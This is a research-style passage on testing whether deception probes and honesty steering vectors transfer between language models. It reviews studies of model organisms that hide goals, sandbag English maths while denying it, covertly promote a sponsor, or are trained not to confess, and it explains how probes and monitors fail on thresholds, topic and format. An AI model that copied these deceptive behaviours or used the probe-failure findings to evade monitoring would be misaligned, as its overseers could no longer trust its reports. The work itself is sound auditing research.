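Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed the problem through the training data. They distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective falsehoods, which people can identify only if they know what the model believes. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to label, and the labels don't depend on which model reads the transcript. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), therefore consists of contextual falsehoods and matching honest statements, plus false statements about facts any competent model knows. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families.

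About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. The label depends on the last reply, so an honest confession to an earlier lie counts as honest, and a probe can't succeed just by detecting a false statement somewhere in the conversation. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length. The dataset's main weaknesses are that only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning and that nearly all the transcripts come from models other than the one being probed.

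They trained four kinds of probe on the activations at six layers. The simplest averages linear probes that read a single token at several layers. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across the tokens of the last exchange and then across layers. At test time they usually add "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript, write in the answer "Yes.", score it, and do the same with "No." Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever the rest of the transcript contributes to both.

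To test for hidden goals, they used eight model organisms based on Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They ran FIBS through each organism and trained a new probe for each one, so the coordinates didn't have to match across models. They then asked each organism about its own goal, which it should lie about, and about the other organisms' goals, which it could truthfully deny having. The axial probe's AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight organisms.

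The eighth organism, bird-labs, which they made themselves, contains the best control in the study. One line of its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer or a free one. With enterprise customers, it steers questions about renting graphics chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free customers, it has no such goal. In validation, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 to free ones, and it denied the goal every time in both settings. The denial is therefore a lie only with enterprise customers, although both settings use the same weights and nearly the same text.

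The probe separated these denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 in the enterprise setting and 0.745 in the free one. At a threshold with a 2% false alarm rate, it flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones. A probe that detected only the topic of hidden sponsorship should have flagged both sets of denials at about the same rate.

The 0.745 deserves more attention, because a perfect lie detector would score 0.5 on this comparison. The free-tier denials are as true as the answers they are compared with. The excess might come from the difference in topic, since only one group of questions is about cloud providers, or from some trace of the enterprise training. An AUROC in the mid-0.7s can therefore arise without any lie, so 0.5 may be the wrong baseline for the other organisms.

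The two tiers also show how easily a transfer test can go wrong. Someone who tested a good probe on bird-labs with the free-tier prompt would catch 2% of the supposed lies and might well conclude that the organism lies by some other mechanism, when in fact it wasn't lying. The model has to show the property on the test prompts themselves, not just on other prompts.

### The maths sandbagger

The one clear failure was on the organism that underperforms on English maths questions. When it denied doing so, the axial probe's AUROC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.71), and at a 2% false-alarm rate the probe caught 13 of 282 lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism, despite its training, doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal when simply asked about it, and they don't think the probe was at fault. If they are right, the organism may lack the property being tested for, as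 with bird-labs' free tier, though here by accident.

They offer two pieces of evidence. One comes from an activation oracle, a copy of the base model fine-tuned to answer questions in plain English about activations inserted into it. They ran the sandbagger on a transcript, recorded its activations at every layer and token, and put them into the oracle in place of a row of dummy tokens, without giving it the text. They then asked the oracle whether the assistant had responded truthfully and used the probability it gave to "no" as the score. The oracle's AUROC on the sandbagger was 0.80, its lowest for any of the eight organisms, and it detected 18 of the 282 lies at a 2% false positive rate.

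The other piece of evidence comes from a test that put an example of the behaviour in the previous turn. The organism first answered a maths question badly and then denied underperforming. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, as one would expect if the example had activated the organism's goal.

I think the oracle's result counts against their reading as much as for it. The oracle did poorly on the sandbagger, but it still ranked the lies well above chance, and it beat the probe on the same transcripts by 0.17 (interval 0.11 to 0.25). If both were perfect detectors, the formula above would put the share of denials that weren't lies at about 74% from the probe's score and 40% from the oracle's, so they can't both be perfect. The probe may have missed something that was there, because it reads six layers of the last exchange, while the oracle reads all 64 layers and the whole transcript.

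The oracle may instead have picked up something other than lying, since all the lies in this test answer questions about maths and all the honest answers are to questions about other goals. Bird-labs' score of 0.745 suggests how much a difference in questions might affect the result, though it comes from a different organism and from the probe rather than the oracle.

Activation oracles also have a mixed record at detecting whether a model has a given property. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to print a section sign in its answer when it thinks it is being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign labels each prompt, and other methods can try to predict that label from earlier activations. Over four benchmarks, the best setting of an activation oracle had a median AUROC of 0.63,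 and the best linear probe had 0.66. The same model without its oracle training, given the same choice of settings, reached 0.58, so the training added little. These scores may understate what oracles can detect, because the sign follows test-like question formats more closely than any wider suspicion of being tested, while Donnelly and colleagues asked about the model's belief in general terms. Still, a weak reading from an oracle is poor evidence that a belief is absent.

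The jump to 0.93 is also hard to interpret, because the added example may reveal in the text which denials are lies. Every lie in that condition follows a maths answer that a judge had identified as deliberate underperformance. The honest denials follow examples from the other goals' subjects, where the sandbagger has no reason to misbehave. A denial of underperforming right after a visibly bad answer is close to the contextual falsehoods that FIBS trains probes to catch, so the organism's goal might play no part in the score. Running the same transcripts through the untrained Qwen model, which has no such goal, would test this. If the AUROC stayed near 0.93, that would show that the text is enough to produce the score.

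There is also evidence that the organism holds the belief. The 94% on held-out maths questions is limited evidence, because the organism was doing maths in those questions and nobody disputes that the goal is active then. The chain of thought in the denials is stronger evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal, and in their printed example the sandbagger reasons that it is trained to underperform on English maths and must not reveal this. They removed the reasoning before running the probe on the transcript. In a separate comparison, they left the reasoning in and omitted the follow-up question, and the AUROC was still only 0.70. If the organism only needed a reminder of its goal, a written statement of that goal immediately before the denial should have produced a higher AUROC.

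The sandbagger could be reciting, since its training transcripts contained such lines. Hollinsworth and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility. The sandbagger tends to reason "I am trained to do X", while other model organisms reason "I do X" or "I know X", and this difference may cause the probe to fail even though the sandbagger holds the belief.

I think the probe more likely than not missed something, but I'm not confident. The 0.63 can't support the claim that the sandbagger lies by a different mechanism, because nobody has established that it was lying in those transcripts.

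A better test is possible because the sandbagger underperforms in English but not in Spanish. One could ask it, in English, whether it underperforms on maths questions in English, and then whether it underperforms on maths questions in Spanish. It should deny both, and only the first denial would be a lie. The questions share a topic and differ by one word, and one could measure the effect of that word by putting both questions to the untrained model. If a probe or an oracle still separated the two denials after correcting for that effect, it would be hard to argue that the model lacked the belief.

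## Check the layer, token position, threshold and strength

A direction that is right for the target model can still fail because of how the experimenter used it. Researchers usually tune the layer, token position, threshold and strength on the source model, and any of these settings may be wrong for the target.

### Finding the layer and the token

Training shapes a model's output but doesn't dictate which layer computes what, so two models can represent honesty equally well at different depths. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used system prompts to make two models dishonest or dismissive, then tried to steer them back at each layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best layers were 23 to 32 of 80, or 29–40% of the way through. In Qwen3.6-27B, the best was layer 32 of 64, or 50%. Matching relative depth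 doesn't solve the problem, because Llama's best layer for honesty, 26, corresponds to layer 21 in Qwen, which is 11 layers too early.

Token positions don't correspond exactly across models either. The last token of the prompt is often a formatting marker, and different models use different ones. In a reasoning model, hundreds of tokens of private reasoning may come between that marker and the answer. The choice of which tokens to steer also affects the result. The dishonest system prompt lowered Llama's honesty score from 93 to 24 out of 100. Adding a fixed vector at every token, including those of the prompt, raised the score to 75, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Adding the same vector only while the model wrote its response raised the score to 38, recovering about a fifth.

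A researcher can sweep over layers and token positions in the target to find the right settings. They fit a native direction at every few layers and at each plausible position, such as the last prompt token, the average over the answer, and the reply to a follow-up question. They then test the transferred direction at the same layers and positions. If the transfer uses a cross-model map, each pair of layers needs its own map.

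The researcher should choose the best combination of settings on one set of examples and report its score on another. Suppose a direction carries no signal, and each test uses 50 lies and 50 honest answers. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.058. In a sweep of 16 layers and 4 token positions, the best of the 64 scores would average about 0.64 if the scores were independent. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still make a useless direction appear to carry a weak signal.

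The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested single-layer linear probes on seven of their model organisms, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deepest layers they used. They note that they identified the best layer on the test examples, so 0.86 is slightly too high. Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing layers on a validation set with separate questions and system prompts. But that set contained prompted lies, and the best layer for those may not be the best for lies from fine-tuning. It is better to set aside some examples of the target behaviour for choosing the layer, splitting them by question so that near-copies of one answer don't end up in both sets.

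### Two kinds of deception in one model

The choice of layer and token position can make a transfer fail even within a single model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Josiah Luikham compared two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt stated a fact, and the user then asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to answer honestly or to deceive by fabrication or omission. In the spontaneous set, the prompt only gave the model a reason to deceive. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard has injured a worker, and reporting the failure would bring heavy fines.

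Luikham labelled the instructed answers by their instructions and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the spontaneous ones. At layer 35 of 80, a probe trained and tested on the response tokens of spontaneous answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.934, compared with 0.530 at the last prompt token. The AUROC at the last prompt token was only 0.604, so a better threshold wouldn't have made the probe accurate. Whether the model would deceive may not have been settled by that point, whereas in the instructed set the prompt already contains the instruction.

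The layer made little difference to probes tested on the kind of deception they were trained on, but a large difference to transferred ones. These are balanced accuracies from one random seed, all measured on response tokens:

| Trained on → tested on | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 | Layer 35 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
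| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.870 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

The sweep should include the transferred direction as well as the native probe. At layers 20 and 25, the native probe works well but the transferred probe scores exactly at chance, and a sweep of the native probe alone would have missed this. The transferred probe may have put every example in one class at those layers, and a different threshold might have made it usable. The study reports AUROC only for layer 35, where the instructed probe scored 0.918 on spontaneous answers.

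Averaged over three seeds at layer 35, the spontaneous probe scored 0.980 on instructed deception, and the instructed probe scored 0.893 on spontaneous deception. The gap looks smaller relative to the native ceilings, which were 1.000 for instructed deception and 0.934 for spontaneous deception. After correction for chance, the spontaneous probe kept 96% of native performance and the instructed probe kept 91%. The instructed probe did this well only when it was trained at the last prompt token and tested on the response, which is an unusual arrangement.

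The asymmetry was much larger when the probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. On spontaneous answers, the instructed probe correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, while the spontaneous probe correctly classified at least 92% of each class on instructed answers. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect more obvious ones. Another possible explanation is that the noisier labels in the spontaneous set kept its probes from relying on features specific to that set. The experiments don't test either explanation.

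### Steering from a position where probes fail

Steering was also asymmetric, but mostly in the opposite direction. Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32 and had the judge score each answer for deception from 0 to 100. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed vector raised the fabrication score from 6 to 85, while adding the spontaneous vector raised it only to 46. On prompts that told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed vector lowered the score from 91 to 7. Subtracting the spontaneous vector lowered it to 38, a drop 63% as large. The exception was omission on spontaneous prompts, where the spontaneous vector did slightly better than the instructed one both when added and when subtracted.

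These vectors came from the last prompt token, where the spontaneous probe had barely worked. Vectors from the response tokens, where probes worked well, mostly steered worse. Subtracting the spontaneous omission vector taken from the last prompt token lowered omission on spontaneous prompts from 50 to 14. With the vector taken from the response tokens, it was 55. A researcher who used probe accuracy to choose where to compute a steering vector would have concluded that steering didn't work.

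One possible reason is that honest and deceptive cases differ only slightly at the last prompt token and vary a lot for other reasons. A probe would do badly at that token, but averaging over many examples could still recover the difference.

The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous deception directions also depended on token position. At layer 35, directions from response tokens had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against a chance value of 0.011. At the last prompt token, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008, so the directions were almost perpendicular. Yet that position gave the best steering vectors, and vectors of both kinds worked on both kinds of prompt. The steering used layers 19 to 32, where the directions may overlap more, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a low cosine at one layer and position is weak evidence that steering won't transfer.

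The random-direction control in this study shows how much of an apparent steering effect can come from disturbance alone. Luikham took the spontaneous scenarios in which the unsteered model had fabricated and counted how many became honest under steering. Subtracting the instructed vector made 96.6% of them honest, and subtracting the spontaneous vector made 86.2% honest. Six random directions averaged 35%. Random directions could score this high because every scenario in this group started as a fabrication, so any change in its label had to be an improvement. Across all the scenarios, including the honest ones, the average fabrication score was between 4 and 11 with the same random vectors and 6 without steering.

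*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a related gap between reading and steering in simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf steered models with function vectors, which are the average activation after correct examples of a task minus the average after incorrect ones. The reading method was the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it favours. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models, steering worked but the lens couldn't find the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in 3. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 gave the right answer 88% of the time, while the lens had it among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

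The information may still have been readable. The lens tests for the answer, whereas the vector may encode which task to perform, and a trained probe might have detected that. Steering tended to work best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens did best at layers 28 to 32. Steering therefore needs its own layer sweep, which shouldn't exclude layers just because a readout failed there.

### A lost direction or a shifted threshold

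A transferred probe can rank the target model's lies above its honest answers and still miss almost all the lies, because its threshold no longer fits. Suppose that in the source model, scores for honest answers and lies are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 for honest answers and 2 for lies. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of honest answers. The table shows how this threshold performs in the target if every score shifts by 1.5, or if the direction no longer separates lies from honest answers at all.

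| Case | Recall | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 37% | 1% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Target, all scores 1.5 lower | 3% | under 0.01% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Target, all scores 1.5 higher | 88% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Target, direction lost | 1% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall and balanced accuracy are almost the same for the downward shift as for a lost direction, and only AUROC clearly separates them. The upward shift is easy to miss because it raises balanced accuracy from 0.68 to 0.84, as the original threshold was stricter than the one that maximises balanced accuracy. But the probe now raises 20 times as many false alarms, so it can't be used at the intended 1% false-alarm rate.

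Many things can shift the scores, including a constant missing from a cross-model map, a different chat format, longer answers, fine-tuning that moves all the activations in one direction, and test prompts unlike those used to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds on answers to ordinary instructions but tested the probes on interrogations about hidden behaviour. Running the same test prompts through the source model helps to show whether the shift comes from the prompts or from the change of model.

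Fixing a shifted threshold requires only honest examples from the target model, scored the same way as the test examples, but it takes many of them. With 100 honest answers, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate depends almost entirely on the highest one or two scores. With 1,000, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Recall at the old threshold shows whether the probe works without adjustment, and recall at the new one shows whether the direction carries over, so it is best to report both.

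A threshold can also be wrong because of a mistake in the code. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. The method it describes averages the probe's scores over the tokens of each response, then sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses exceed it. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all harmless responses. When they corrected this, recall on a roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

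Recall could only fall if the corrected threshold was higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless responses. This could happen if some short harmless responses had high average scores, since they would contribute few tokens to the pool but would each count as a full response. The correction didn't change any scores, so it wouldn't change the AUROC. Cooney and colleagues' own version of this probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on their trained organisms but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52.

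The FIBS probes show a similar gap, though it is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on questions that are politically sensitive in China, which Chinese models often answer falsely. On Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, the two most flexible kinds caught every false answer, while the small neural networks caught 43% and the linear probes 17%. None of the four kinds flagged any honest answers.

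The threshold may not explain the whole gap between the AUROC of 0.98 and the recall of 17%, because the two figures use different scores. The AUROC uses the difference between the "Yes." and "No." scores, while the recall uses the "Yes." score alone, which may separate the answers less well. The absence of false alarms is better evidence of a shift in the scores. There were at least 100 honest answers, so a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate should have flagged about five. This evidence is still limited, because many of the answers are responses to the same few questions.

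The errors went the other way in the smallest models. In the answer-key test, the two more flexible kinds of probe flagged 20–97% of honest answers in Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, using a threshold that was again meant to flag 5%. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained separate probes for each model, so the probes only had to transfer from the FIBS data to a new kind of question. A threshold can therefore fail this badly even without transfer between models.

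### Finding the right strength

For steering, the corresponding setting is the strength $\alpha$. The best way to check it is to plot a dose-response curve, which shows how the behaviour changes as $\alpha$ goes from negative to positive. Adding a working vector should usually push the behaviour one way and subtracting it should push it the other way. The effect should usually grow with the magnitude of $\alpha$ until the text starts to become incoherent.

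Testing only one strength can give the wrong answer because that strength may be too low or too high. When Luikham subtracted the instructed vector from a model that had instructions to fabricate, the fabrication score fell from 91 to 67 at strength 0.5 and to 7 at strength 1, so the lower strength had 29% of the effect. If another model needed twice the strength, a researcher who reused strength 1 might see a similarly small effect and take it as a sign of a partly different mechanism. Too high a strength can also hide an effect. Adding the spontaneous vector to spontaneous prompts gave fabrication scores of 36, 46 and 29 at strengths 0.5, 1 and 1.5, while coherence fell from 98 to 93 to 68.

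Models can differ greatly in the size of their activations, so the same vector can be a large push in one and a tiny push in another. A vector of length 8 is 40% of an activation of length 20 but only 4% of one of length 200. Nadaf found that function vectors in Gemma had lengths of around 280, while those in Mistral were around 10. A sensible starting point is to scale the vector to the average activation length at the chosen layer of the target:

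$$h' = h + \alpha\,\overline{\lVert h\rVert}\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. This doesn't remove the need for a sweep, since Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of scaling and still needed a much lower strength for Gemma.

Herbster and colleagues used a different unit. They defined $\alpha=1$ as a push equal to the average distance between the honest and dishonest examples along the direction. In these units, the best fixed strengths for honesty were 4 in Llama and 5 in Qwen, and those for compassion were 2 in Llama and 3 in Qwen. The values are close enough to suggest that this unit carries over between models better than raw length, although two models are too few for a thorough test. Anyone transferring a vector would have to measure the distance again in the target model.

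Each point on the curve also needs a coherence check, because broken text can be mistaken for a behavioural effect. Herbster and colleagues chose the settings that best restored the desired trait while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of the model's normal answers. In one of Luikham's tests, subtracting an omission vector taken from response tokens lowered coherence from 91 to 48. The omission score rose from 80 to 95, which looks like a reversed effect, but garbled answers also leave out the facts.

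A language model that judges the answers may not catch this. Luikham checked the judge against human ratings of 120 answers. The judge and the human agreed on whether an answer was deceptive about 86% of the time without steering, but only 73% of the time at the highest strength. Among answers the judge scored below 90 for coherence, its average score was 50 and the human's was 24. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and can be checked without a judge. Luikham's model had a perplexity of 4.8 without steering, and 7 to 9 with the better vectors at strength 1. Random vectors of the same strength raised it only to about 5.2. The random vectors therefore disturbed the model less than the vectors they were meant to control for, and matching them on perplexity would have made the comparison stricter.

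Sometimes steering fails at every strength. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes call a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The range of usable strengths shrank as the models grew, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. A commenter pointed out that the experiment used very few questions and the simplest kind of vector, and the author suspects that planting a specific false fact is unusually hard. But if the pattern holds more widely, a vector might fail to transfer from a small model to a large one because the large one is harder to steer. In that case, a vector built from the large model itself should fail too.

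### Two steering failures

*AuditBench* provides an example of a failure caused by the tool. It had an AI investigator try to discover each organism's hidden behaviour, and one of the investigator's tools was an honesty steering vector. On two groups of organisms trained not to confess, the investigator succeeded about 35–39% of the time with this tool and 42–44% of the time without steering. Someone could have concluded instead that the training had stopped honesty steering from revealing the organisms' secrets.

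Herbster and colleagues then raised the success rate on the same groups to 83–91% with a new honesty vector. They computed it from the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and copied it directly to the organisms fine-tuned from that model. They used 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. In each scenario, the model gave one honest answer and one evasive one.

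They also changed how they applied the vector. They computed $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$, the position of each token's activation along the honesty direction, and left the token alone if $\rho$ was above the probe's boundary $m$. If it was below, one method moved it to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflected it across the boundary:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

With $\alpha=1$, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below. The size of the shift therefore depends on how dishonest each token looks, so one fixed strength doesn't have to work for every token.

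These methods also have a threshold problem, because they depend on $m$ being in the right place. In Llama, ordinary text often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the fixed-target method altered tokens that needed no correction. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped by about 16 points, while Qwen's changed by less than one. The reflection method lowered Llama's accuracy by only about 3 points and still did well on *AuditBench*, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the higher discovery rate.

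The improvement shows that honesty steering could elicit the organisms' secrets. Because the data and the method both changed, it doesn't show which made the difference, and Herbster and colleagues credit both. They also compared their tool with an unsteered baseline but not with a random vector of similar strength. A random vector might also have weakened the effect of the training against confession, though it would have to weaken it a lot to double the discovery rate.

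*Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, by Liu and Sreedhar, describes a failure whose cause is less clear. They studied cognitive biases, such as ignoring base rates, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The two models have the same architecture, but the second learned to write out its reasoning by imitating a stronger model. In both models, they took a probe direction from just before the model began to write and added it at a constant strength. On the three kinds of question where the models were most vulnerable to bias, the share of Llama's answers that showed the bias rose steadily from 31% to 69% as the strength went from +5 to −5. None of Llama's outputs became incoherent.

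In the reasoning model, steering at four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, produced only small changes with no steady trend. At layer 31, the share moved by 5 points over the whole range of strengths. A probe could still detect the bias in the model's activations.

The steering strength may have been too low. In further tests aimed at the final answer, the vector again had no effect, but it also barely changed the model's predicted probabilities. The position may have been wrong too, since the direction came from a point before the reasoning began, and Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear probe's ability to separate the cases changes during the reasoning. Using a probe direction could also have contributed, since such directions steered much worse than mean differences in Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness tests. Liu and Sreedhar therefore claim only that a fixed direction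 of this kind can fail to control a bias that remains decodable. They don't rule out success with a calibrated strength that varies during generation, or with vectors at several layers.

A stronger test would compute a mean-difference vector in the reasoning model, using tokens from its reasoning, and increase the steering strength until the text began to break down. If the bias still didn't change, neither insufficient strength nor the use of a probe direction would be a likely explanation.

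## Check whether the direction learned topic, format or trigger tokens

A direction can fail to transfer even with the right layer, token position, threshold and strength, because it may encode something besides the misbehaviour. If every lie in the source data is about medicine and every honest answer is about cooking, the direction will encode the difference in topic as well as lying. You can't detect this from the score on the source data, because the difference in topic makes the two classes easier to separate.

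### How a near-perfect probe becomes useless

Suppose two models represent lying in exactly the same way, so that lies differ from honest answers by one unit along a direction $c$. In the source data, the lies also have a different topic, which moves the activations three units along a direction $t$ at right angles to $c$. The difference in means is then $v=c+3t$, with length $\sqrt{10}$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a direction $\hat w$ of length 1 has

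$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\hat w\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the class means in the test data. In the source, $\Delta=v$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{10}/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.99. If all the test examples in the target have the same topic, $\Delta$ is only $c$. The source direction then picks up $1/\sqrt{10}$ of a unit, and its AUROC is 0.59.

| Topic in the test examples | Source direction | Clean direction $c$ | Native direction |
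|---|---|---|---|
| Differs as in the source | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Same for lies and honest answers | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Differs in some unrelated way | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Differs in the opposite way | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Anyone who chose between the source direction and the clean direction by their source scores would pick the wrong one. Logistic regression wouldn't help, because when noise is equal in all directions, the best separator is the difference in means.

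The case with an unrelated topic is the easiest to misread. The two models lie in exactly the same way, but the transferred probe keeps only 18% of the native probe's above-chance performance. Because the source and native controls both score 0.99, this looks like good evidence of different mechanisms. Comparing the directions doesn't help either, because if the target's topic direction is $t'$, the cosine between $c+3t$ and $c+3t'$ is $1/10$, even though both contain the same concept part $c$.

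Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a similar effect in real models for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, wrapped identical task text in all 36 combinations, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each. Directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations had a cosine of only 0.37, even though the model, concept and tasks were the same. A direction can therefore be almost perfectly reproducible on new examples and still depend heavily on wording.

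### Topic and phrasing

The most direct test for a topic confound is to run the probe on benign twins, which match the misbehaving examples in topic and structure but contain no misbehaviour. A probe that flags the twins about as often as the misbehaving examples has learned the topic or structure.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran this test on probes for malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used for training. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes reacted to individual words too, and misclassified 40–80% of harmless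 questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

The recovery suggests that the probes had learned how malicious prompts are phrased. Confirming this would also require paraphrasing the harmful originals, because a probe that classifies every paraphrase as benign would score just as well on the twins.

These probes also failed on new datasets within the same model, a failure that could be mistaken for one of transfer between models. One probe, trained in Llama-3.1-70B on a single set of malicious questions, recognised 0.5% of the harmful prompts in one new dataset and 0.4% in another. A researcher who had changed the model and the dataset together might have blamed the model. Running the target model's test prompts through the source model guards against this mistake and also helps to diagnose a shifted threshold.

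A text classifier is a quick first check for whether surface features could explain a probe's score. Wang and colleagues trained one that only counts words and short phrases, and it was usually more than 95% accurate on the same datasets. Noël found that word counts separated the standard test set for evaluation awareness with an AUROC of 0.993. A high probe score on such data is weak evidence that the probe detects anything deeper than surface features, although the classifier's success doesn't prove that the probe uses them.

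One can check a steering vector by extracting a second vector from benign data on the same topic. If the source organism gives bad medical advice, one can compute this vector from the difference between good medical advice on the same questions and good advice on other subjects. If the second vector changes the target model as much as the misalignment vector does, the original effect came from the topic. The insecure-code direction that backfired in Li and colleagues' medical organism would need the same check, with secure code as the benign data.

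### Output and prompt format

Format is a strong confound because models represent features such as lettered answer options very clearly. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages of similar length. The probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the user messages. When a model rewrote user messages in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style.

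A second probe trained on all four combinations of context and format did much better. It labelled only 7.2% of the reformatted user messages as evaluation, and it recognised all of the conversational test prompts, which the first probe had missed entirely.

But the second probe may not have learned the concept either. The four combinations came from four different collections of text, and so did the probe's test prompts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any two collections from the other two. One could check this by training a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and ordinary messages in one class and the two mixed combinations in the other. If that probe does equally well, the second probe's success is only weak evidence of evaluation awareness. A fifth, unseen collection would be a better test. Devbunova tried 920 prompts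 from two safety benchmarks, and the second probe classified none of them as evaluation. This result is hard to interpret because the prompts are tests but read like harmful requests from real users.

Researchers can correct for a format mismatch in a transfer test by extracting the direction again in both models with matched formats. If the mismatch caused the failure, the transferred direction should now work, and its cosine with the native direction should rise (where the coordinates match). If nothing changes, format is an unlikely cause.

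A direction can depend on wording even when the two sides of each pair are matched. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs that share a task and match in style, length and topic, and argues that this makes unrelated features unlikely to matter. But Noël's pairs had identical task text, and the directions still depended mostly on how the framing was worded. The source and target therefore need the same framings, preferably several.

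### Shuffled-label control tasks

A control task, an idea that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, repeats the whole procedure with labels that mean nothing. For a direction built from pairs of activations $a_i$ and $b_i$, Noël flips the sign of each difference at random:

$$d(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(a_i-b_i),\qquad s_i\in\{-1,+1\}$$

The examples, the layer sweep and the scoring stay the same. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high a direction with no content can score.

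Noël applied the control to published scores for four models from an earlier study by Manek. Each score was the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. The released code formatted the prompts in two ways, which gave eight comparisons. On average, the shuffled directions reached 70–116% of the published score, and no model's score was clearly higher than theirs under both formats. A score of this kind can be well above zero by chance, because it takes the best of many layers and ignores the sign.

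In a transfer test, one would shuffle the source labels, rebuild the direction and transfer it to the target as usual. If the real direction scores no better than directions built from shuffled labels, the test provides no evidence of transfer. However, a higher score doesn't rule out a topic confound. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to topic along with everything else, so the contaminated direction $c+3t$ would easily outscore the shuffled-label directions in its own source data. The meaningless grouping of whole datasets is therefore a useful second control task.

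### Trigger tokens in backdoored models

A backdoored model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The trigger and the misbehaviour occur together in the source data, so a direction that separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones may represent either. A direction that represents the trigger would be useless in a model with a different trigger, even if both models misbehaved through the same mechanism.

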